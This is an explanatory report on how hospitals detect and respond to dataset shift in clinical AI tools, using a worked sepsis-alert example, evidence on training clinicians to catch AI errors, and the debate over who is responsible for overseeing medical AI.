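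The report should go to someone who can act on it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, a hospital quality leader says that most organizations may have no one assigned to monitor AI, although they do for medications and equipment. AHRQ recommends adding AI-specific categories to the hospital's existing incident reports and setting a clear route for investigating them. Staff would then not have to learn a separate system. If a patient may have been harmed, the clinician should state that at the top of the report.

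Dr Evans should get a reply the same day telling her who is investigating and how to treat the alert in the meantime. Later, she should hear what the investigator found, even if nothing was wrong. Davis and colleagues note that after visible errors, the person who reported them and others trust the tool less, and that hospitals have to explain their corrections to win that trust back. A clinician who never hears back is also less likely to report the next problem.

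### The committee's options

The times in this table are rough estimates. Changes to a commercial tool may take longer, because often only the vendor can make them.

| Option | Time | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Hours | A plausible suspicion | Staff ignore the warning, or start to ignore the tool |
| Restrict use to unaffected patients | Hours to days | Knowledge of who is affected | The shift is wider than it seems |
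| Convert the changed input | Days to weeks | Samples measured both ways | The conversion is wrong for some patients |
| Reset the threshold | Days to weeks | Recent scores, preferably with diagnoses | It hides real cases or doesn't fix the ranking |
| Recalibrate the scores | Days to months | Recent scores, usually with diagnoses | It corrects for the wrong kind of shift |
| Retrain the model | Months | Many recent patients with diagnoses | The new model makes new errors |
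| Return to silent mode | Hours | None | Patients lose the tool's help |
| Switch off | Hours | None | The same, and no new scores to study |

Whoever issues a warning should specify which patients or inputs it concerns and what to do about them, because a nurse can't act on "use with caution" alone.

Converting the input can fully repair a model if the same measurement now arrives in a different form. Finlayson and colleagues report that the intensive care mortality model that failed after a change of data software worked with both the old and new software once its inputs were changed. Conversion would not be enough for some new troponin tests. The older tests were positive almost only during heart attacks, but the newer ones are positive in many other conditions, so the result means something different and the model itself needs updating.

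Resetting the threshold was the remedy in the Scottish and London screening programmes, where the ranking of women by risk was still good, but it can't fix a ranking that is no longer accurate. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, models that detect heart murmurs did poorly on one outside collection of recordings, and changing the threshold made little difference.

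When diagnoses are available, *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends keeping the model fixed, first recalibrating its scores on one group of patients, then choosing a threshold that reaches a preset sensitivity, and finally testing the result once on a separate group. Reusing the first group for the test would make the new threshold look better than it is.

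The number of patients with the disease limits how precisely sensitivity can be measured. In the Boston sepsis study, 1,000 stays contained about 33 cases. With that few cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could be off by about 17 percentage points in either direction. Collecting 300 cases would take about 9,000 stays.

### Matching scores without diagnoses

After a scanner change, a hospital can sometimes recalibrate the model without knowing any patients' diagnoses. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a method that matches scores by rank. If 5% of women scored above 60 on the old scanner and 5% score above 75 on the new one, the software converts a new-scanner score of 75 to 60.

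The researchers, some of whom worked for a company that develops breast screening AI, tried this on mammograms from three unfamiliar types of scanner. They measured performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For one scanner type, this had fallen to 0.30, and matching the scores raised it to 0.65. For the other two, matching hardly changed the measure but largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 examinations were enough for the matching, which a busy screening centre could collect within days. Unlike a new threshold, the method also keeps the scores comparable, so a 60 means roughly what it meant before.

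Correcting a model's scores to match last year's assumes that prevalence has stayed about the same and that the model still ranks patients correctly. If the disease had really become twice as common, the software would lower patients' scores until they looked like last year's, hiding the increase. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of the shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that people can look for other causes.

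### The risks of retraining

Retraining is a risky response to a shift because the model would learn from patients whose treatment the tool has already influenced. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, with models that predicted death or kidney injury in the first five days. OR Manager (2023) reports that retraining could make such models worse, because acting on their predictions changes the link between how patients present and what happens to them. This happened in the low blood pressure example, where the new model learned from successfully treated patients that high-risk patients were safe.

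*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) presents retraining as an option only after an investigation has found the cause. After a sudden change, there may also be no new data to retrain on yet. Davis and colleagues point out that some corrections have to wait until the hospital has collected enough of it.

### Switching off or continuing

Silent mode is usually better than switching a tool off. Both protect clinicians from its errors, but in silent mode the hospital can still see the scores and test a repair on them. Yousef and colleagues caution that a silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond once they see the output again.

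Either way, patients lose whatever help the tool still gave. In the thousand-case example, clinicians who caught only 30% of the damaged tool's errors did better without it, making 150 wrong decisions instead of 172. But that assumes they still work as well alone as they did before the tool arrived. If reliance on the tool means they would now make 180 wrong decisions alone, stopping makes things worse, at least until they regain their skills. A hospital that has cut staff because of a tool faces the same difficulty.

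Continuing to use the model also takes time that other patients need. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee, as saying that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

The response depends on whether the tool is raising too many alerts or missing cases. If it raises too many, a warning next to each alert may be enough for a few days, because everyone who might act on an alert will see it. If it misses cases, those patients have no alert for the warning to appear beside. Staff then have to check every patient as if the tool did not exist, and the committee has less reason to leave it on.

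Hospitals rarely publish accounts of withdrawing a tool because of a shift, and Michigan's pause in 2020 is still the usual example. So it is hard to say how long such pauses typically last or what hospitals check before using the tool again.

### Stop rules and downtime plans

A stop rule states in advance when a hospital will suspend a tool, so nobody has to argue about it during a crisis. Yousef and colleagues recommend setting one threshold for a warning and another for stopping. They also recommend validating the tool again before it returns to use and having a plan to restore an earlier version if an update fails. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* lists three triggers for suspending an experimental system: performance below a set level, a confirmed adverse event, or a request from the ethics board. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects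 research (AIHSR)* adds that the plan should specify what the team will measure, how often, and who has to act on the results.

None of these gives a number that every hospital could use. Yousef and colleagues leave the limits to each laboratory, which is sensible because a tolerable error rate depends on the disease. Limits that are too tight cause frequent false alarms. A hospital that plots one point a month on a control chart for each of 30 tools should expect about one false alarm a year with limits at three standard deviations, and about 16 with limits at two. The narrower limits would suit a decision to investigate, and the wider ones a decision to stop using the tool.

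Staff can safely stop using a model only if they know what to do instead. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* calls for written manual procedures for outages, since some fertility decisions can't wait. Under the trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, staff return to standard care whenever the fracture software is unavailable, and the trial team logs each occasion centrally.

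Hospitals need a plan for working without the AI even if their data never shift, because the software can also fail. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an overloaded processor stopped the AI for 14 days, during which the hospital took 3,610 chest X-rays. Radiologists were still reporting the images as usual, so nobody had to improvise. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a children's emergency department lost its AI on about 16 study days because of failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems. Its doctors were used to working without the software because the study switched it on only every second day. A department that had used it every day for two years might have coped less well.

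### From the first suspicion to a repaired alert

The owner of the sepsis alert receives Dr Evans's report on Wednesday afternoon. The alert normally appears in 140 of the hospital's roughly 1,000 weekly stays, or 20 a day, but since Monday it has appeared 33 times a day. The owner compares the alert's inputs with last month's and finds that the average lactate result jumped on Monday while the other inputs stayed the same.

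On Thursday morning the committee leaves the alert on, because the new test makes scores too high and the alert should still catch the patients it used to catch. The committee stops the alert from paging the emergency team automatically and adds a line to each one: "Lactate results read high since Monday. Repeat on a ward analyser before relying on them." It also sets a stop rule that puts the tool into silent mode if there are more than 50 alerts on any day or if a false alert leads to serious harm.

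By the following Monday, there have been 230 alerts in a week, and 21 of them were correct. The positive predictive value has fallen from 14% to 9%. One member suggests that sepsis has become rarer and proposes the prevalence correction, but the wards have confirmed the usual number of cases, and rarer sepsis would have reduced the number of alerts. Another member wants to raise the threshold until there are 140 alerts again. That would miss some sepsis among the roughly 40% of patients who have no lactate test, whose scores are as accurate as before.

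The committee decides to convert the input. The laboratory runs 100 leftover blood samples on both tests and finds that the new results are about 1.4 times the old ones over the whole range. The owner computes each patient's score twice, once with the old result and once with the new result divided by 1.4. The two scores are on the same side of the threshold for 98 of the 100 patients, compared with only 88 without the conversion. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, 100 samples are enough to show this improvement, whereas comparing sensitivity before and after the change would take months.

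The vendor installs the conversion in a second copy of the model and runs it in silent mode alongside the live one for a week. The second copy raises 143 alerts and flags 20 of the 21 patients with sepsis whom the live version catches. The committee looks up the other patient and finds that he crossed the alert threshold only because his lactate result was inflated, so the model would have missed him with the old test too.

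Two and a half weeks after the first report, the corrected model goes live, with the earlier version ready to restore if something goes wrong. The owner tells all the wards what happened, thanks Dr Evans and removes the warning. For the next month, the owner checks the number of alerts every day and how quickly staff respond to the correct ones, since they may have got used to dismissing alerts. The data team marks the lactate results from the new test in the stored records, so nobody later retrains the model on a mixture of two scales. The laboratory adds the owner to the list of people it must consult before changing a test.

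## Training clinicians to supervise AI tools

Dr Evans doubted the sepsis alert because she knew it used lactate and remembered an email about a new lactate test. A doctor who had only learned that AI makes mistakes would have had no special reason to doubt it that week. Training can teach clinicians about AI in general, teach them one tool's intended use and known failures, or let them practise catching errors. These kinds of training are often all called "AI literacy", but they prepare clinicians for a dataset shift to very different degrees.

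### Which knowledge helps when the data change

A general course on AI might explain how developers fit a model to data from past patients and why a language model can invent facts. A clinician who has taken it knows that dataset shift can happen, but not which changes affect the tools on their own ward.

Knowledge of a specific tool is the most directly relevant to dataset shift, because it lets a clinician connect a change in the hospital with a change in the tool's output. A list of the tool's inputs is probably more useful for this than a list of its known failures, since a shift can cause new ones. Practice in catching errors matters most when nobody has heard of a change and the only clue is a wrong output after months of correct ones.

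Suppose a shift raises a tool's errors from 50 to 200 per 1,000 X-rays, and 160 of the 200 occur among the 300 X-rays from a new scanner. Radiologists have time to check 300 X-rays carefully, and they recognize 80% of the errors they check:

| Which 300 X-rays they check | Errors among them | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 60 | 48 | 24% |
| Those from the new scanner | 160 | 128 | 64% |

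The radiologists work equally hard in both rows. They catch more errors in the second row because they know about the scanner and know that the tool may depend on it.

### Trained physicians and a language model's errors

The best-known trial in this area tested physicians with general AI training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for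 three of the six cases.

| | No errors inserted | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups got the same advice. If the two groups scored equally on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

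Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have lost 20 or 40 points. Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the difference could be due to the loss of good advice.

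A companion trial has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* studied 60 physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, and all 60 had received the training.

Evidence from outside medicine gives little reason to think that general knowledge of AI will help clinicians much in supervising it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning followed incorrect recommendations from a model. They did so even when they could usually do the task alone, had information suggesting they should have very low confidence in the model, and knew enough to understand that information. The paper recommends giving users a small amount of relevant information about a system rather than a lot, which also favours teaching clinicians about the particular tool they use.

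### Warnings on top of training

The team behind the Pakistani trials has since tested whether warnings at the moment of use help trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. This time everyone faced the errors, and only one group got help with them. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. The software averaged the ratings from three language models of different families.

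Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is worthwhile, but the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

It is less clear that such warnings would work after a dataset shift. The researchers had planted errors in one model's advice, so the other three had a good chance of disagreeing with it. If a new note template leaves out a patient's medicines, all the models will receive the same incomplete record and may agree on a wrong answer. The benchmark figure would also stay the same while the tool's accuracy on local patients fell. A hospital could update the warning after finding a shift, but it would have to find the shift some other way.

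### Practising on an AI's mistakes

Some researchers have tried to change how people rely on AI by teaching them about it. Chiang and Yin studied such lessons for laypeople in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance* (2022). In another study, He and colleagues tried something closer to practice in catching errors. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They judged each review alone, then saw an AI's answer, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and could change their own.

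Some participants first completed eight practice reviews, and the AI was wrong in four of them. For each review, they decided whether the AI was right, corrected its highlights where they disagreed, and then learned what they had missed.

This practice reduced reliance on the AI but didn't make that reliance more appropriate. Participants underestimated the AI afterwards, and He and colleagues suspect that seeing its weaknesses so early put them off. The practice set may also have contributed, since someone who took it as typical would conclude that the AI was right only half the time. A hospital that trained its staff the same way might only replace overreliance with underreliance.

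An older experiment on industrial control gave a more encouraging result, within limits. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the system miss a fault, while the others were only told that it might fail.

People who had experienced the missed alarms checked the alarm function more closely and made fewer omission errors. But they were just as complacent as the others about the system's diagnoses, and made as many commission errors, in which they followed a wrong diagnosis. They had become more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced. The study had 24 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and it could easily have missed a smaller effect on commission errors.

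If clinicians learn in the same way, practicing on false sepsis alerts would do little to prepare them for an alert that stops appearing. This is a particular problem for dataset shift, because the next failure may be a kind that nobody thought to include in the training.

A 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that experts are affected as well as beginners. The result from Bahner and colleagues is compatible with this, because omission errors fell but were not eliminated. The review also finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do on most hospital wards. Giving nurses fewer patients might help them catch more errors than giving them more training would, though the studies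 here did not compare the two.

### Students who never learn to work alone

This training assumes that clinicians have the medical skill to recognize an error once they look for it. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) distinguish three ways AI could undermine that skill. Besides deskilling, they warn of never-skilling, the failure to develop essential skills, and mis-skilling, in which an AI's errors or bias reinforce incorrect behaviour.

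A student who has always had an AI's answer on the screen may never learn to do the task without it, a problem called never-skilling, and will be unprepared when the tool fails. Mis-skilling, or learning a tool's errors, is especially relevant to dataset shift because a student who learns from a tool after the data have changed can pick up its new errors and keep making them after the hospital has fixed it.

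Some evidence suggests that beginners have trouble catching AI errors. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than others. But neither finding shows that using AI caused the weakness, because students already knew less medicine than specialists before AI arrived.

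According to Developments Today, a group of researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* worry most about the earliest stages of training, when heavy dependence on AI could block the development of basic clinical reasoning altogether. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* compares such fears with the alarm over calculators in schools in the 1960s, which proved unfounded because schools adapted, though it calls the likeness superficial and raises other concerns. The comparison is also weak for dataset shift, because a change in the patient population can make an AI model less accurate, and calculators have no similar problem.

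The evidence is too thin to settle this. A feature in JMIR, a digital medicine journal, contrasts the Polish colonoscopy study with a report that radiology residents who had examined X-rays with AI made fewer errors. In the feature, Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI at a medical school, points out that the two studies can't really be compared because they differ in population, design and specialty.

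### A teaching method for the ward

Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI for supervising students who have used AI. The name stands for "diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement" (Medical Brief, *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*). HealthManagement.org's summary, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, explains the steps. Suppose Dr Evans is supervising a student who has asked a language model about a breathless 58-year-old woman, and the model has suggested pneumonia.

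1. **Diagnosis.** Dr Evans asks how the student reached the diagnosis, which tool he used, what he typed, and whether the answer replaced his own reasoning or added to it. He realizes he never mentioned that the woman had a knee replacement two weeks ago.
2. **Evidence.** She asks what supports pneumonia and what counts against it. The woman has no fever or cough. She also asks what he knows about the tool's limitations and the evidence for using it, and she may have him present a case without AI to see how he reasons alone.
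3. **Feedback.** The student says what he thinks he missed, both in the medicine and in his use of the tool. He now suspects a blood clot in the lung.
4. **Teaching.** She explains why surgery raises the risk of clots, and why a fuller prompt might have produced a better answer.
5. **Recommendation for AI engagement.** She advises him on how to use AI next time.

For the last step, the method distinguishes two styles of working. A "centaur" gives some parts of the task to the AI and keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout and repeatedly refines its output. Supervisors should steer students towards the centaur style when a task is risky or uncertain, and allow the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk tasks.

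The method is practical because supervisors already discuss cases with students and need no new equipment. It is still a proposal, and its effect on how many AI errors students catch is unknown. The summary advises clinicians to concentrate on judging individual outputs because most teachers and students can't evaluate a whole tool. That is realistic, but reviewing one case at a time won't reveal a moderate shift. At the evidence step, supervisors could easily add the question, "Has anything changed recently in the information this tool receives?"

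### What educators and agencies ask for

The three kinds of lost skill have become a common theme in medical education. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the UW School of Medicine and Public Health, reports that the Association of American Medical Colleges has made them central to its national programme for training teachers. It also describes an emerging agreement that students should have protected time early in their training to solve problems themselves, and then learn to use AI thoughtfully and openly. This approach focuses on clinicians' own abilities, which would help a doctor judge a suspicious output, but it doesn't address how a doctor would learn that a tool had changed.

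Handling dataset shift requires knowledge of the particular tool, and AHRQ's advice comes closer to covering this. It recommends that hospitals teach staff how each tool should work, what its known limitations are, when to question it and how to intervene. Hospitals may need to include this training in onboarding and continuing education. AHRQ also acknowledges that clinicians may get a new tool with minimal explanation, so it suggests questions they can ask on their own. These cover the tool's documented accuracy, its effect on clinical outcomes, whether it was validated on diverse populations, how accurate it is for particular groups, whether it tends to hallucinate or make biased predictions, and when it is less reliable.

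These are good questions when a tool first arrives, but none covers whether the hospital's patients, machines or records have changed since the tool was validated. AHRQ mentions monitoring, but mainly as a task for the institution, which should compare the tool's real-world performance with the vendor's figures. When information about a tool is missing, AHRQ tells clinicians to watch the output closely and share what they see. A shift calls for the same habit even when the information was complete, because that information may now be out of date.

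Checks before launch have a similar limit. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinizes every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This can keep poor tools away from them, but a tool that passes can still deteriorate later.

The 2021 checklist by Finlayson and colleagues could fill much of this gap without a long course. One page for each tool could list its inputs, the machines and patients it is meant for, its current version and the person to tell about a change. Someone would also have to keep the page up to date, which is probably harder than writing it.

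### Regular practice without AI

Clinicians could preserve their skills by working without AI from time to time, most obviously by switching the tool off on some days. On those days, patients would lose any benefit the tool provides.

If a breast screening service that examines 50,000 women a year had results like those of the Swedish MASAI trial, reading one examination in ten without AI would mean finding about seven fewer cancers a year at screening (5,000 women × 1.4 per 1,000). Radiologists' reading workload would rise by about 8%, because reading without AI takes nearly twice as much work.

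*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A doctor who did 30 colonoscopies a year without AI would therefore find adenomas in about three or four fewer patients than with it. In the trial with the larger gain, the additional adenomas were mostly small, so the harm from missing them would be less than these numbers suggest.

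Clinicians can practice on old images without putting patients at risk, and the hospital can choose cases with known diagnoses and give immediate feedback. An hour a month for 30 radiologists would take 360 hours of staff time a year. This kind of practice would suit radiologists and pathologists better than endoscopists, who also have to steer the camera.

The evidence that any of this preserves skill is weak. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, occasional practice was not enough to prevent it. But if the fall had another cause, the study is not evidence about whether practice is needed. AHRQ points to aviation, where the remedies for over-trust and lost manual skill included training that emphasizes human judgement and the limits of automation, but pilots' work is very different from radiologists'.

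A useful trial would randomly assign doctors who use AI every day to either regular practice sessions without it or no such sessions. After a year, it would test both groups without AI, and again with an AI that makes errors. The second test is essential because a doctor may still be able to read an image alone but not use that skill when an AI's answer is on the screen.

### Simulated tool failures

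A hospital could also have clinicians practise on old cases with a tool set up to give wrong advice. Doing this in live care would put patients at risk.

The error rate for such a session is hard to choose. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a trainee needs about 100 cases to see five errors, which takes over three hours at two minutes per case. If half of the cases contain errors, ten cases and 20 minutes are enough, but the trainee may leave with the exaggerated distrust that He and colleagues observed. For 200 doctors, the long version takes about 670 hours of staff time and the short version about 70. Telling trainees the tool's true error rate afterwards might make the short version safer, but this is a guess.

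The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that training should include both false alarms and missed cases. To prepare for dataset shift, trainees also have to practise noticing that the tool has changed. A session could present 100 old X-rays in order of date, with those from the fiftieth onwards taken on a new scanner, and include a notice about the scanner among several routine emails. This would show whether trainees connect the notice to the X-rays. Instructors shouldn't expect trainees to detect a moderate drop in sensitivity by counting, since that took 29 patients with the disease in the earlier calculation.

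A trial is still needed to compare this session with a general AI course and with no training. Some months after the training, researchers would change the data without warning. They would need to count how many errors clinicians catch, but also how often they reject correct advice and report shifts that haven't happened. Otherwise, a course that made clinicians distrust all AI advice would look like a success.

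Such a trial would also have to be larger than those so far. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 50% to 60%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of AI errors that each group must face is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

If each physician faces three errors, as in the Pakistani trials with planted errors, that means about 130 physicians per group. The number would be higher in practice, because answers from the same physician tend to be similar. The Pakistani trials had 44 and 72 participants in total.

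## Who is responsible for oversight

Training clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors makes sense only if catching them is the clinicians' job, and most current policy treats it that way. Medical Protection, a British organization that indemnifies doctors and dentists, says that most frameworks, including its own, expect a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off on what the AI produces. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

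The argument for this arrangement goes roughly as follows:

1. The clinician sees the patient and knows things the tool doesn't.
2. The clinician can recognize a wrong output.
3. The clinician has the time and authority to reject it.
4. So the clinician is the right person to answer for the result.

The conclusion also needs the assumption that whoever had the last chance to stop an error should answer for it.

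### Knowing the patient

An AI tool receives only its inputs, while a clinician can look at the patient, ask a question or phone the family. The Nevada nurse who objected to giving fluids knew that fluids could harm a patient on dialysis. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* cites this kind of situational awareness as a reason AI can't currently replace clinicians. This awareness is even more useful after a dataset shift, because a new laboratory test can distort a sepsis score but doesn't change whether the patient is confused or short of breath.

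A clinician's knowledge of a patient is an excellent guide to treating that person but a poor way to tell whether the software still works. A doctor at the bedside can't see that the hospital's servers have started to receive different data, and a radiologist may never meet the patient.

### Recognizing a wrong output

Clinicians are most likely to catch errors in tasks they do at least as well as the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of software that classifies bowel polyps during colonoscopy. Experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and the software 71.6%. When the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1%. Medical Economics also reports that in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, pairing people with AI improved results where people alone did better than the AI. When dataset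 shift makes a tool less accurate, clinicians will outperform it on more tasks, so a human check could become most useful when the hospital needs it.

The same meta-analysis is also the best evidence against relying on clinicians. In the studies where the AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check it made the results worse. In the mammography experiments, even very experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion.

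Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that the safety of AI shouldn't depend so heavily on human vigilance, because people are prone to error and unreliable at staying watchful. They would still keep the clinician involved, and they suggest design strategies to make vigilance more effective. Wachter has since argued in a book that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care.

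AHRQ adds that many tools do not clearly explain their output. If software marks a scan as probable cancer without an explanation, the radiologist has no reasoning to check and has to reread the whole scan.

### Time and authority to reject it

Clinicians have the formal authority to overrule a model. A sepsis alert only recommends treatment, and a doctor may ignore it. Checking a model's output can also be quick, especially for a radiologist who already has the image open to write a report.

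Staff don't have time to check every patient just in case the model has changed. In the Boston sepsis data, the model raised alerts in 140 of every 1,000 stays. At five minutes each, checking those alerts would take about 12 hours. Checking the other 860 stays for cases the model missed would take about another 72 hours.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. Abulibdeh and colleagues' 2026 *Lancet* article, *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that under such pressure, human oversight often becomes a cursory approval that reassures people without protecting them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from the legal scholar Nicholson Price that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. Hospitals in those settings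 may also be the least able to pay for statistical monitoring, so they would depend most on their clinicians, even though those clinicians have the least time.

Using the authority to override an AI can also create work and legal risk for the physician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which the AI marks as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

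Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A doctor can usually intervene for one patient by ignoring an alert, but she can't change the alert threshold, restore an earlier version of the software or stop the same alert from reaching her colleagues.

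### Answering for the result

Professional bodies hold that clinical judgement belongs to the clinician, however good the software becomes. The American College of Physicians says that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI's role is to assist. Advisory Board (2026) calls this the prevailing view.

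One reason is that only a person can be held accountable. In the focus groups reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, participants disagreed about how reliable human decisions are, and some thought AI might do better in specific situations, but they agreed that AI should support clinical reasoning without replacing it. The paper itself argues that clinicians remain accountable even when their judgement is unreliable, while an AI can produce a decision that is mathematically valid but ethically unacceptable. A defender of this view could add that a doctor who was allowed to blame the tool would have less reason to check it.

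Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) object in *JAMA Health Forum* that this asks too much. As Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarizes their argument, hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but doctors are responsible for deciding when to follow or override it. An opaque tool gives them little help in telling good advice from bad. The extra work and pressure could lead to burnout and so to more errors. The article cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for bad outcomes involving AI. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes the physician's position as "no-win".

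Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop allows faster deployment of AI while shifting responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. If the clinician is ultimately responsible for safety, a company has less reason to fix a known weakness or explain when its tool is likely to fail.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. There are good arguments for letting a doctor judge whether her patient has sepsis after a hip operation. But if the laboratory changes its lactate test, someone has to check whether the sepsis alert still works across many patients. The doctor can report what she notices, but she has neither the data to answer that question nor the power to act on the answer. The arguments for relying on clinicians therefore support making her responsible for her patient's treatment, but do little to show that she should be responsible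 for whether the tool works.

### Would the AI do better alone?

Some critics would remove the clinician from the process. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030. They use the meta-analysis of 106 experiments to argue that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks it tends to make the results worse. Two of the four have a commercial interest in the question, since one is a venture capitalist and another runs a digital health company.

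The thousand-case example from earlier shows how a shift affects this argument. There, clinicians also rejected 4% of the AI's correct advice, which counts against them:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, clinicians catch 50% of errors | 50 | 63 |
| After it, they catch 50% | 200 | 132 |
| After it, they catch 12.5% | 200 | 207 |

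While the tool works well, clinicians who check its output add 13 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. After a shift they prevent 68 per 1,000, provided they still catch half of the tool's errors. If all errors are equally bad, the human check is worth having when more than about 16% of cases (13 ÷ (13 + 68)) occur after a shift but before the tool is repaired. If shifts are rarer, or someone else finds them quickly, the AI does better alone. Clinicians who have stopped checking properly don't help even after a shift.

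Autonomy would therefore make the hospital's monitoring more important. With no clinician to override the tool, the hospital would lose overrides as a warning sign, along with the informal complaints that many hospitals depend on. Price also wants regulators to evaluate medical AI in the long run as a tool that works without constant supervision, which would require more than an evaluation before launch.

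### Dividing the duties

For the near future, Price proposes that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear and limited roles in overseeing AI, backed by training and continuous monitoring. Patil and colleagues want hospitals to track patient outcomes when doctors use AI, look for patterns in where it helps and where it fails, and share these with the doctors. *Beyond Automation* calls for escalation routes and audits, and warns against assigning responsibility just by having someone sign off at the end of an algorithmic process. The *JAMA* summit report *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers, regulators and health systems to evaluate tools together as hospitals put them into use. Stanford Medicine (2025) summarizes this as shared responsibility throughout a tool's life.

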